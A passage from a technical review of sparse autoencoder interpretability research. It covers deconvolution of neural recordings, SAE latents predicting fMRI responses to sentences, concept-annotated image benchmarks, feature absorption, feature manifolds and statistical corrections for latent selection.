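*Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals* (Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues, 2025) presents DUNL (Deconvolutional Unrolled Neural Learning). Whereas the SAE on POYO+ treats every time step as a separate vector, DUNL models a recording as a sum of short response shapes, called kernels, each of which can start at any time and have any strength. Suppose a kernel has the values 1 and 0.5 on successive time steps. An event of strength 2 at step one and another of strength 1 at step two produce the signal 2, 2, 0.5, because the tail of the first response overlaps the start of the second. DUNL infers the times and strengths of the events from the signal. Its encoder repeats the steps of a sparse-coding algorithm many times, while a standard SAE encoder makes a single pass.

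This suits neurons that respond to one event in several ways. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ba (2025) describes how DUNL split dopamine neurons' responses into one component for how noticeable an event was and another for its value. A person still has to label the components, and Ba asks whether they are the true ones.

How much labelling remains depends on the experiment. In *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments*, Costa, Matias and colleagues (2025) applied DUNL to dopamine signals from a mouse freely exploring objects in a box. They expected the ventral striatum, a deep brain region, to carry only information about value, and the dorsal striatum to mix value with events such as movement and threat. The most stable fits had one kernel in the ventral part and two in the dorsal part. That agrees with the hypothesis, but identifying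 what the extra kernel responds to would require comparing it with the animal's behaviour.

*Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice* describes the opposite arrangement. The researchers controlled the timing of each puff of odour and allowed DUNL to place events only at those times. This builds the link to the stimulus into the model, which then learns the shape of each neuron's response and its strength for each puff.

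## Spoken sentences and human brain responses

The SAE in the mouse study worked on the output of a network that received brain recordings. Researchers can also test whether latents from an SAE trained on a language model, which receives no brain recordings, predict brain activity. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) computed latents for 200 English sentences and used them to predict people's brain responses to hearing them. Here the latents describe the stimulus, and the external variable is the brain's response.

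### The recordings and the latents

In *A two-dimensional space of linguistic representations shared across individuals*, Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain responses with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Their 7-tesla scans had voxels 1.8 mm wide. Eight proficient English speakers heard 200 six-word sentences, such as "Three sisters preceded her in death", three times each. Averaging the responses across the three hearings leaves 200 numbers per voxel, one for each sentence.

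Tuckute and colleagues found two response patterns that all eight people shared, which together account for about 32% of the explainable variance. The first rises with processing difficulty. It correlates at 0.57 with reading time and at −0.70 with ratings of how often people expect to meet such a sentence. The second rises with abstractness and correlates at −0.52 with rated concreteness. Lepori and colleagues used these patterns to define four groups of voxels (hard-to-process, easy-to-process, abstract and concrete). Each group contains 160 voxels, the 20 best-matching from each person.

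To get latent values for each sentence, they fed it to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, passed the activity at each token through an existing SAE, and averaged each latent over the sentence. They mainly used a Matryoshka SAE with about 32,000 latents in five nested groups. The first 128 latents are trained to roughly reconstruct the activity on their own, and each later group adds finer detail, so the early latents tend to be the most general.

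### Selecting latents with LASSO and refitting with ridge regression

The model of each voxel is a weighted sum of latents plus surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives each token, averaged over the sentence. With far more latents than sentences, an ordinary regression could fit the data perfectly and still predict nothing new. Lepori and colleagues therefore keep the 8,000 latents with the strongest individual associations and fit a LASSO regression, which minimises:

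(1/2n) Σ(y − ŷ)² + α(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Here y is the measured response, ŷ the predicted one, n the number of sentences and w the weights. Many SAEs use the same L1 penalty in training, but apply it to activations instead of regression weights. If all variables had a standard deviation of 1 and the latents were uncorrelated, each latent's weight would be its correlation with the voxel, moved towards zero by α, and LASSO would drop any latent whose correlation was smaller than α in absolute value. With α = 0.2, correlations of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 would give weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.

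LASSO makes the weights it keeps too small, so it is used only to select the latents. Ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and rarely sets any to zero, then fits new weights for the selected latents. The ridge regression includes surprisal whether or not LASSO selected it.

To score the model, Lepori and colleagues divide the sentences into five parts. They choose latents and fit weights on 160 sentences, predict the responses to the other 40, and repeat this until they have predicted every part once.

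Random splits like these can be misleading when neighbouring stimuli are related. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, re-analysed three popular datasets in which people read or heard sentences, passages or stories. When neighbouring stimuli could fall on both sides of the split, a model given only information about which stimuli were close in time predicted brain responses about as well as the language model GPT-2 XL. The 200 spoken sentences avoid this problem because they are unrelated and each person heard them in a new random order every time.

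### The noise ceiling

No model of the sentences can predict the part of a response that changes from one hearing to the next. The noise ceiling is the share of variance that a perfect model could explain. Tuckute and colleagues estimate the noise variance from the differences between the three hearings of each sentence. They then take the variance of the averaged responses and subtract a third of the noise variance, because averaging three hearings leaves that much noise behind. The remainder is the signal variance. If S is the standard deviation of the signal divided by that of the noise, the ceiling, in the form given in *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*, is:

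noise ceiling = S² / (S² + 1/3)

Lepori and colleagues mostly kept voxels with S above 0.4. At 0.4, the ceiling is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.33), or 32% of the variance, and the highest possible correlation is the square root of that, 0.57. A raw correlation of 0.30 would count as 53% of the maximum. Normalising makes scores comparable across voxels with different amounts of noise, but it can make modest predictions look strong.

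The ceiling is an estimate. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* reports that, in one test on real fMRI data, ceilings were higher when the calculation ignored correlations in the noise over time. The formula also counts every change between hearings as noise, even a real change such as a sentence becoming less surprising by the third hearing.

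### Surprisal as a separate predictor

On average, 18 latents from the Matryoshka SAE predicted a voxel nearly as well as the model's dense activity, which has 2,304 numbers per token. Both did significantly better than surprisal alone for abstract and concrete voxels, but not for hard-to-process voxels.

The result for hard-to-process voxels partly reflects how they were selected, since they were the voxels that best matched a pattern correlated with surprisal. The language regions provide a fairer test because a separate task, comparing sentences with strings of nonsense words, identified their voxels. The latents clearly improved predictions in the temporal lobe language regions but did not significantly improve them in the middle frontal gyrus. With only eight people, the study could easily have missed a small gain in the frontal region.

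Leaving surprisal out of the regression could make latents appear to explain responses that are due to processing difficulty. Suppose a voxel responds only to difficulty and its correlation with surprisal is 0.6. A latent for technical vocabulary has a correlation of 0.5 with surprisal, because technical words are rare. The latent's correlation with the voxel will then be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, well above the 0.14 needed for significance with 200 sentences, and the voxel will seem to respond selectively to technical subjects. Once surprisal is in the regression, the latent explains no additional variance in the voxel's response.

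However, adding surprisal at the ridge step controls for its influence on the scores better than its influence on which latents are selected. The initial filter examines each latent alone, and LASSO can choose latents that act as proxies for surprisal. A safer method would remove surprisal's contribution from both the responses and the latents before selecting any latents. Even then, surprisal is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and the analysis could still attribute effects of difficulty that surprisal misses to the latents.

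### Latents that track the number of tokens

Two of the latents that LASSO chose most often, numbers 44 and 71, fire on the first token of a text, whatever its meaning. If such a latent has an activation of 12 on the first token and zero on the rest, its average is 2 in a six-token sentence and 1.2 in a ten-token one. The average therefore measures sentence length in tokens. All the sentences have six words, so the token count varies mainly because the language model splits rare words into pieces. Lepori and colleagues noticed this and labelled both latents "Token Count".

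A latent of this kind can predict a voxel's response for several reasons. Rare words are harder to process. Averaging surprisal over tokens also hides some of the difficulty, because a sentence with a total surprisal of 60 bits averages 10 bits over six tokens but only 6 bits over ten. The regression can use the token count to correct for this. The explanation may also be acoustic. Tuckute and colleagues adjusted the speed of the synthesised voice to make every sentence last two seconds, so sentences with longer words were probably spoken faster. Adding token count and speaking rate as separate predictors would help distinguish these explanations.

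Summing over tokens instead of averaging would keep latent 44 at 12 in both sentences, but the values of latents that fire on many tokens would grow with the token count. In another study, Hadidi and colleagues found that using only the last token, instead of a sum or average, put one class of language models at a disadvantage in one of their datasets.

### One latent in 156 of 160 voxels

To interpret the voxels, Lepori and colleagues refitted the regressions on all 200 sentences and recorded which latents LASSO selected and the sign of each weight. Latent 79, which responds to descriptions of places and scenes, had a negative weight in 156 of the 160 abstract voxels. Latent 40, which responds to informal talk about emotions and relationships, had a positive weight in 144 of them. Both results fit the earlier finding that these voxels respond more strongly to sentences that are hard to picture.

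The 156 voxels are not independent evidence, because they were chosen for matching the same response pattern. Any latent that tracks that pattern well is likely to be selected in most of them. The result therefore shows only that latent 79 tracks the abstractness pattern in all eight people. That is still informative, because the pattern came from brain data alone and LASSO could have selected any of thousands of other latents.

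The labels come from texts that strongly activate each latent, and they may not describe what a latent does on these short sentences. People have already rated how much each of the 200 sentences makes them think of places, so one could check latent 79's label directly by correlating its activations with those ratings.

### What 200 sentences can say about 32,000 latents

Only about 11,000 of the latents fire on any of the 200 sentences, and only 222 fire on 50 or more. A latent that fires on a single sentence cannot improve the cross-validated predictions, because in each split it fires in either the training set or the test set, but not both. Chance correlations are also a serious problem. Among 11,000 independent latents unrelated to a voxel, the best would typically correlate with it at about 0.28. Cross-validation protects the prediction scores from this, but not the lists of selected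 latents, which come from fits to all the sentences.

Many latents are also correlated with one another, and LASSO is poor at selecting among near-duplicates. Suppose latents A and B are identical and predicting the voxel requires a total weight of 0.4. The L1 penalty is the same whether A gets all of the weight or each latent gets 0.2. If the two differ slightly, LASSO tends to keep the one that fits the noise better. Ridge regression would split the weight because its penalty is squared, and 0.2² + 0.2² is half of 0.4², but LASSO may already have removed one of the latents.

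A latent's absence from a voxel's list is therefore weak evidence that the two are unrelated. This matters for one of the study's subtler findings, that a latent for people involved in events (number 94) has negative weights in abstract voxels but does not reliably predict concrete ones. Lepori and colleagues interpret this as a real asymmetry between the two groups, but a similar latent might have taken latent 94's place in the concrete voxels. Comparing latent 94's plain correlation with each group could test this.

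To test how stable the lists are, they repeated the selection on two separate halves of the sentences. Of the 15 latents chosen most often in each half, 11 were the same. For single voxels, the overlap (latents selected in both halves divided by latents selected in either) was 0.24 in the abstract group and 0.19 in the concrete group. If each half selects 18 latents, the two halves share about six or seven. This is far more than chance, but most of the latents listed for any one voxel would change with different sentences. The latents that recur across many voxels and people are much more trustworthy.

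The shortage of sentences also affects Lepori and colleagues' conclusion that the brain shares the language model's general features more than its specific ones. They base this on the finding that the 128 most general latents predicted the language regions better than all the other latents combined. They point out that each of the five groups has a similar number of latents that fire on at least 50 sentences. But these make up 45 of the 128 latents in the most general group and only 37 of the 24,576 in the most specific, where finding the useful latents is much harder with 160 training sentences. Drawing equal numbers of latents from each group, matched for how often they fire, would make the comparison fairer.

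### Voxels that respond to people

Some voxels responded reliably to the sentences but matched neither of the two shared patterns. Latents and surprisal predicted most of these voxels' responses poorly. To look for groups among them, Lepori and colleagues took the latents selected for one voxel, kept the signs of their weights, and tested whether those latents could predict the responses of each of the other voxels. They found a group of 32 voxels with similar latents, including ones for emotions and relationships, people in events, and possessive pronouns.

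They then fixed ten latents and their signs and searched 1,490 more voxels. The ten latents predicted 275 of these well. In the five people with more than three matching voxels, 178 of the 264 well-predicted voxels (67%) matched at least seven of the ten signs, compared with the 17% expected if each sign were equally likely to match or not. Of these 178 voxels, 80% lay in the left temporoparietal junction, a region involved in thinking about other people's minds, compared with 23% of the well-predicted voxels with fewer matching signs.

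The location is the best evidence, because the search used no anatomical information. The voxel counts exaggerate the strength of the evidence, since neighbouring voxels share both signal and noise. In the language regions, 13% of the voxels were exact duplicates, created by mapping each brain onto a standard surface. The search also used the same people and sentences as the original discovery. A stronger test would use new sentences about people, matched to other sentences for surprisal and token count.

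### The control and the replications

As a control, Lepori and colleagues tried to predict the responses from mismatched language-model features. The correctly matched features did better, so not just any large set of numbers predicts the responses equally well. But mismatching the features disrupts their relationship to token count and speaking rate as well as to meaning, so the control cannot rule out token count and speaking rate as confounds. Swapping latents only between sentences with similar surprisal and the same token count would be more informative.

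The replications used two datasets from 3-tesla scanners. In one, five people read 1,000 sentences, and in the other, people listened to nine stories. In both datasets, as in the main study, the improvement of latents over surprisal was smallest in the middle frontal gyrus and largest in the anterior temporal lobe. The latents selected most often in the story data also overlapped with those in the main study.

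This supports the regional pattern but not the findings about small groups of voxels, because both replications used responses averaged over whole regions. The datasets are also not fully independent, since the 200 spoken sentences were originally drawn from the 1,000 written ones. The story recordings extend a dataset in which Hadidi and colleagues found that position in the story and the number of words per scan explained nearly all the variation in brain responses that GPT-2 XL explained. Lepori and colleagues left out the first 100 seconds of each story when scoring, which should remove much of the effect of position, but they describe no predictor for word rate. They also didn't retrain the SAE with another seed, so it's unclear whether a second SAE would have a counterpart to latent 79.

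### Types of meaning across the cortex

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, used longer recordings, in which eight people each listened to about six hours of stories. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-4 sort the latents into types, such as semantic and syntactic. Human annotators checked a sample and changed 11% of the semantic labels. Ridge regression then predicted the brain from each type, with whole stories held out for testing. The results for one middle layer of GPT-2 XL include several useful baselines:

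| Predictors | Mean correlation with brain responses |
|---|---|
| All latents | 0.304 |
| Semantic latents | 0.285 |
| A language model's answers to questions about the text | 0.278 |
| Principal components of the model's activity | 0.251 |
| Random latents with the same total variance | 0.213 |
| The same number of random latents | 0.198 |
| Ratings of single words, such as concreteness | 0.194 |

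The random baselines show that the advantage of semantic latents does not come just from their number or size, but they don't control for word rate or position in the story, which Hadidi and colleagues found to be important in other recordings. The answers to questions did almost as well as the semantic latents and are easier to interpret.

Guo and colleagues also report that replacing the semantic latents with their average values lowered r² by 0.14. This is hard to interpret, since the full model's r² was only 0.092. Refitting the regression without these latents gave a clearer result, with the correlation falling from 0.304 to 0.194. Like the ablation of SST-linked latents in the mouse study, both results describe the fitted regression and not the brain.

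The study's main question was whether different kinds of meaning match different brain regions. Before examining the SAE results, the researchers used three earlier research programmes to predict which of five regions would go with each of five kinds of meaning, such as emotion or space. Their predictions covered 10 of the 25 possible pairings. Seven pairings were significant after correction for multiple tests, and six of those had been predicted, compared with about three expected by chance. Ratings of single words produced only two significant pairings, but four ratings per word are a much less flexible set of predictors than thousands of latents.

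This regional pattern seems to conflict with Lepori and colleagues' finding that latents chosen for a voxel in one language region predicted voxels in other language regions about as well as voxels in the same region (0.50 against 0.51). The two studies defined their regions differently, which may explain much of the difference. Lepori and colleagues located the language regions separately in each person, while Guo and colleagues used the same anatomical map for everyone and included areas outside the five standard language regions. Tuckute and colleagues found that broad anatomical regions vary more in their preferences than individually located ones, probably because they include voxels from neighbouring brain networks. Stories may also engage areas that isolated sentences do not. Analysing both sets of recordings with the same SAE and individually located regions would show how much of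 the disagreement remains.

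## Images with annotated attributes

With labelled photographs, researchers can start from a fixed list of variables that people have already marked on every image and check whether each has its own latent. In the brain studies, researchers had to work out afterwards what the latents responded to. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested birds and everyday scenes this way in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. Small groups of latents consistently matched the attributes better than single latents did.

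### Matching latents to labels

The bird photographs come from the dataset CUB-200-2011, which has labels for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern. The everyday scenes come from MS-COCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of object. Klotz and colleagues passed the photographs through two widely used image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and kept the single vector that each model uses to summarise an image. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs on these vectors, with 128 to 4,096 latents per SAE. About 32 latents were active per image in all but the JumpReLU SAEs, which is also the average number of attributes on a bird photograph.

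Because the labels are binary, Klotz and colleagues binarize the activations too, counting a latent as on whenever its activation is above zero. They discard information about strength on purpose, because they want a latent that fires weakly for one concept and strongly for another to score badly.

The simplest way to match a latent to an attribute is to pick the one with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Picking the best of up to 4,096 latents inflates this score, so Klotz and colleagues run the same procedure on an untrained SAE of the same size and subtract its score. This removes much of the inflation, though an SAE with random weights is probably easier to beat than the partly frozen SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues used. Some existing measures of interpretability failed even this easier check. One gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones,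 and another hardly distinguished trained SAEs from random activations.

### Searching for a group of latents

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show a bird, and 20 of those birds are owls. Latent A fires on the 80 birds that aren't owls and on nothing else. Its precision for birds is 1.00, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.89. Latent B fires on 70 of the same 80 birds, with an F1 of 0.82. Latent C fires only on the owls, with an F1 of 0.33.

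Taking the two latents with the highest scores gives A and B, which together still miss every owl. Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, the method of Klotz and colleagues, picks A and then removes the 80 birds that A covers from the target. Only the owls remain, so B now scores 0 and C scores 1. A and C together fire on all 100 birds, which raises F1 to 1. The search stops when another latent no longer improves F1, or at a set limit, usually three latents. The preferred version chooses each latent using a variant of F1 that favours precision, because later latents can add images that earlier ones missed but cannot remove false positives.

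The removal step makes a large difference. On the everyday scenes, groups of up to ten latents scored 0.34 above the untrained baseline for Matryoshka SAEs with 256 latents and 0.40 above it for those with 2,048. Taking the ten best individual latents instead gave 0.08 and 0.16, because every extra latent added its own false positives. When Klotz and colleagues raised the limit to 20 latents for one SAE on the bird data, half the attributes still used five or fewer.

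A group counts as on when any of its latents is on, which suits a category that has split into subtypes but not an attribute that depends on a combination of latents. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly, which an SAE might represent with one latent for stripes and another for the belly. The attribute requires both, but a group of the two would also be on for a bird with striped wings or any bird with a visible belly. Some attributes that seem to lack a good match may therefore match a combination of latents that the search cannot express.

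All the SAEs scored well below a linear probe fitted to the original vectors. The image models hold more information about the attributes than these small groups of latents recover.

### Pairs of images that differ in one attribute

A latent can match an attribute because of a confound. Most cardinals have red crowns, so a latent for cardinals would match the attribute "red crown" even if it responded to the shape of the bill. Images of the same bird with a crown of another colour would help separate the effect of crown colour from that of bill shape.

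Klotz and colleagues made such pairs with an image-editing model. In 2,933 pairs, the edit changes one attribute of a bird, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one. In another 2,534, the edit removes every instance of one kind of object from a scene. People reviewed all the retained scene pairs, but only the bird pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. In a later blind check, reviewers rejected about 11% of a sample of the unflagged bird pairs, so roughly one bird pair in ten is probably still faulty.

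The paired test's score rises when the group matched to the new attribute switches on and the group matched to the old one switches off. Suppose 100 edits replace a solid breast with a spotted one. The "spotted" group is on for 20 birds before the edit and 70 after, a change of +0.5. The "solid" group goes from 80 to 50, a change of −0.3. The score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8, out of a possible 2. Edits to the scenes only remove objects, so the maximum score there is 1 and the two datasets' scores are not directly comparable. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero on both datasets.

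The groups were less selective than this suggests. When an edit did not change an attribute, the group matched to that attribute still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues call this drift low, but if the figure for birds covers all 312 attributes, one edit flips about 65 groups that should not have changed. Many groups share latents, so a few unstable latents could cause much of this, and faulty edits will have added to it. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the main score, so a group that switches on in 15% of pairs and off in another 15% has an average change of zero.

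Klotz and colleagues describe the test as causal, which is right in the sense that they intervene on the image, so a consistent response shows that the attribute affects the latent. The test cannot show that CLIP uses the latent for anything, because they don't intervene on the latent itself.

### Where matching and the paired test disagree

Among the SAEs trained on CLIP vectors of birds, those with better statistical matches generally also did better on the edited pairs, as expected if matching is a reliable guide. The exception was the TopK SAEs, whose matches improved up to 2,048 latents while their scores on the edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. Part of this difference could come from the choice of attributes, since the matching score averages over all 312 and the edits cover only 43.

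That explanation doesn't work for the everyday scenes, where the edits cover 79 of the 80 kinds of object. Match scores improved as the SAEs grew, then levelled off. The paired scores of the TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs rose at first but fell at the largest sizes. Across all the SAEs, the two scores were almost uncorrelated for groups of latents and negatively correlated for single latents.

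One failure that Klotz and colleagues show suggests a reason. In a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents, the latent matched to "sports ball" fired most strongly on four tennis pictures, one of which contained no visible ball. A latent for tennis scenes can match the label well because tennis pictures usually contain a ball, but it need not switch off when an editor removes the ball. Larger dictionaries have room for more latents of this kind.

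Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized dictionaries. Their results for DINOv2 support this less strongly, because the decline on scenes was mild and the Matryoshka SAEs did best on the edited birds at the largest sizes.

Some of the mismatches occur because the labels make a distinction that the SAE didn't learn. Of the four images that most activated the group for "orange upperparts", three showed birds whose orange feathers were on the underside, so the group seems to respond to orange birds in general. For the rare attribute "purple underparts", none of the top four images matched.

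### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a latent for a general property in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower latents in a larger one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation as a whole. A group search can recover the general property if each narrow latent is accurate and the limit on group size is high enough.

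Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered it while studying how Gemma-2-2B represents the first letters of words (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). The model had to complete prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", for which the right answer is always known. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 fired on words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the model could name that word's first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

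Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the letter S, which showed that it was representing "starts with S" in place of the missing latent. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction a probe had found for "starts with S", about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from its decoder direction before the ablation, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

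Latent A in the bird example has the same defect. Every image that activates it shows a bird, so a researcher who looks only at its strongest activations will call it the bird latent. Its failure to activate on owls appears only in a set of labelled images that includes them. This failure would also affect an edited pair in which an owl is removed from a scene, because latent A would be inactive in both images.

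This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors for the features "starts with S" and "short", so that the word "short" has the activity vector p + c. If the SAE has one latent for each feature, both have an activation of 1 and the L1 penalty is 2. The SAE can instead give the "short" latent the decoder direction p + c, while its encoder switches off the "starts with S" latent whenever c is present. One latent with an activation of 1 then reconstructs the activity vector exactly, and the penalty falls to 1.

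In Chanin and colleagues' toy dataset, the general feature occurs in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The average total activation is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 without absorption and 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25 with it. In their proof, the decoder direction p + c can grow to a length of 1.41. If decoder directions must have length one, as is usual, the absorbing latent needs an activation of 1.41 and the average is 0.27, which is still lower than without absorption. Absorption does not make reconstruction worse.

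Absorption can also be partial. In toy data where the general feature varied in strength, its latent fell from 1.00 to 0.22 when the specific feature was also present at the usual strengths. Klotz and colleagues would count 0.22 as on, so their matching would not detect such weak absorption. With a higher threshold, 0.22 would be counted as a miss.

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked at words whose first letter the probe classified correctly but for which all the latents for that letter were inactive. They counted a word as a case of absorption only if a single other latent was partly aligned with the probe's direction and had a much larger ablation effect than any other latent. This measure probably underestimates absorption, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. The measure also stops working after layer 17,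 because by then the model has copied the letter information to a later token. Within these limits, they found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

Later work still uses the first-letter task as a standard test. *Tree SAE* (2026), which builds hierarchies of features into the SAE, uses it to measure both absorption and splitting. *HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for a nearly opposite outcome, in which a shared latent for fruit replaces the separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. The shared latent loses the detail that distinguishes the fruits but needs only one activation. If k specific features are present and each adds a detail of size α, dropping the details adds kα² to the reconstruction error and removes k − 1 activations. The shared latent therefore gives a lower loss when the sparsity weight λ exceeds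 α²k/(k − 1). With three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375, and above it a researcher would find no separate latent for apples.

### Angles, dates and positions

Yes-or-no labels suit an attribute like "has a striped breast" better than a continuous one like the angle of a line. A network can represent an angle θ as a point on a circle, with coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). Latent activations can't be negative, but four latents pointing at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. A point at 45° needs two of them, with a total activation of 1.41, whereas an extra latent pointing at 45° could reconstruct it alone with an activation of 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours more latents, each covering a shorter stretch of the circle.

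Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, saw this when they trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle. They worry that a large SAE could use most of its latents on a few common continuous variables and never learn rarer features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. However, when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the extra latents stopped helping early on. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is closer to real networks.

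This kind of tiling also occurs in language models. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes ten latents that track how many characters a model has written on the current line. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. The researchers found them by averaging each latent's activation at every character count, as one would map a neuron's response to gratings. An ordinary correlation can miss such latents. If angles are spread evenly from 0° to 360°, a latent that fires only between 160° and 200° has a correlation of zero with the angle.

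Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, ask how well SAEs preserve continuous variables such as temperature, colour and the day of the week. A manifold is a curve or curved surface on which a variable's values lie. They distinguish between capture, shattering and dilution. In capture, a small fixed group of latents is active for every value, and the latents' relative strengths give a value's position on the manifold. In shattering, different values activate different latents. Dilution lies between the two, with many overlapping latents and no compact group that accounts for the whole variable.

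They trained five kinds of SAE on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each variable, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the curve the group could reconstruct. The improvement levelled off only when the group had many more latents than the number of dimensions the curve occupies, which is the pattern of dilution. Single latents could also be misleading. In most of the SAEs, some latents responded to the last digit of a year, and so fired once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A researcher who tested only the years 1960 to 1969 might mistake a last-digit latent for one about a particular year.

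Without labels, it is difficult to know which latents belong together, and similar decoder directions turned out to be a poor guide. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with an Ising model, a tool from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or separately, after allowing for how often each one fires and for the other latents. Latents for Monday and Thursday rarely fire together, and this strong tendency to fire separately is a sign that they belong to the same variable. The comparison with other measures was small, with only nine latents from three variables. The method also found a group that nobody had been looking for, made up of latents for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts.

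An alternative is to change the SAE so that its basic unit is a small block of directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structuring Sparsity* on artificial sums of circles, spheres and other shapes. Individual blocks explained 93 to 97% of the variance of the true shapes, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. They built the data to fit the block method's assumptions, so some advantage was to be expected. Their result for InceptionV1, an older image model, is more informative. Researchers already knew that its neurons and SAE latents each detect curves in a narrow range of orientations, but a single block covered the full circle of orientations.

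### The encoder limits the shapes an SAE can find

The shape of the region in which a latent fires also depends on the type of encoder. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when a weighted sum of the activity passes a threshold, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network represents small, medium and large objects as 1, 2 and 3 along one direction, with equal numbers of each. One latent can pick out the large objects by firing above 2.5, and another the small ones by firing below 1.5. No single latent can pick out only the medium ones, and the highest F1 for them is 0.67, from a latent that fires on either medium and large objects or medium and small ones.

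Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, tested sparse autoencoders on clusters of points in two dimensions. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most about 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK keeps only the k largest latent activations for each input, which gives the latents' regions more flexible shapes, but using the same k throughout assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents. On clusters that occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

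Hindupur and colleagues also designed an encoder, SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance between the activity vector and a learned reference point. It reached an F1 of 1 for both kinds of cluster in two dimensions. On vectors from DINOv2, its best latents matched a few image classes perfectly, including French horns and gas pumps. But SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and it can divide one concept among too many latents. Its tests also used concepts that never occur together, unlike the attributes of a bird.

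## Review sentiment and headline clicks

Picking the best of several thousand latents inflates its score, so Klotz and colleagues compared their image latents with those of an untrained SAE. Two studies of text use more general statistical methods to account for such a search. One looks for latents associated with the sentiment of film reviews (a stimulus variable), and the other for latents associated with clicks on headlines (a behavioural variable).

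### How many latents pass by chance

Suppose an SAE has 32,768 latents and none is related to the label. Each has a 1% chance of passing a significance test at 0.01, so about 328 will pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.01 / 32,768, or about 0.0000003. The chance of even one false positive is then at most 1%.

With 4,096 sentences, a latent needs a correlation of about 0.04 with the label to pass at the 0.01 level, and about 0.08 to pass after the correction. Many latents with weak but real links to the label would therefore fail the corrected test.

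Researchers who want a list of candidates for further study can usually accept a few false ones. They can control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the latents they select. The most common method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, uses the loosest p-value threshold that meets a target rate. If 432 of the 32,768 latents have p-values below 0.001, chance would account for about 33 of them, or 7.6%, which meets a target of 10%. If 773 pass at 0.01, chance would account for about 328, or 42%, so that threshold is too loose. The procedure's guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of correlated ones, but latents can be correlated in ways it doesn't cover.

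These corrections work only if the researcher counts every latent they looked at. Among 32,768 unrelated latents, the smallest p-value is typically about 0.00002, which would be convincing if the researcher had tested that latent alone. Researchers can easily lose count, especially after trying several layers, SAEs and thresholds. Testing on separate data avoids this problem because that data played no part in choosing the latents. It can also allow a milder correction. After choosing 20 latents on one set of texts, a researcher needs a p-value of only 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 on a second set.

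### Decoy latents for review sentiment

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the false discovery rate with knockoffs, artificial decoys for the latents. Enkhbayar used 4,096 samples from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. An existing SAE turned the activity of one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, into 32,768 latents, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation.

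Each of the 512 latents gets a decoy, which is a column of artificial activations. Swapping any latents with their decoys must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, and the decoys must carry no information about the label beyond what the real latents carry. Generating the decoys without looking at the labels is enough to meet the second condition, but the first is harder to meet. For example, if a latent for exclamation marks has a correlation of 0.6 with a latent for praise, its decoy must have the same correlation with the praise latent. An exclamation latent that looks useful only because of this correlation is then compared with a decoy that shares it.

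A logistic regression with an L1 penalty predicts sentiment from the 512 latents and their 512 decoys together. Each latent gets the score:

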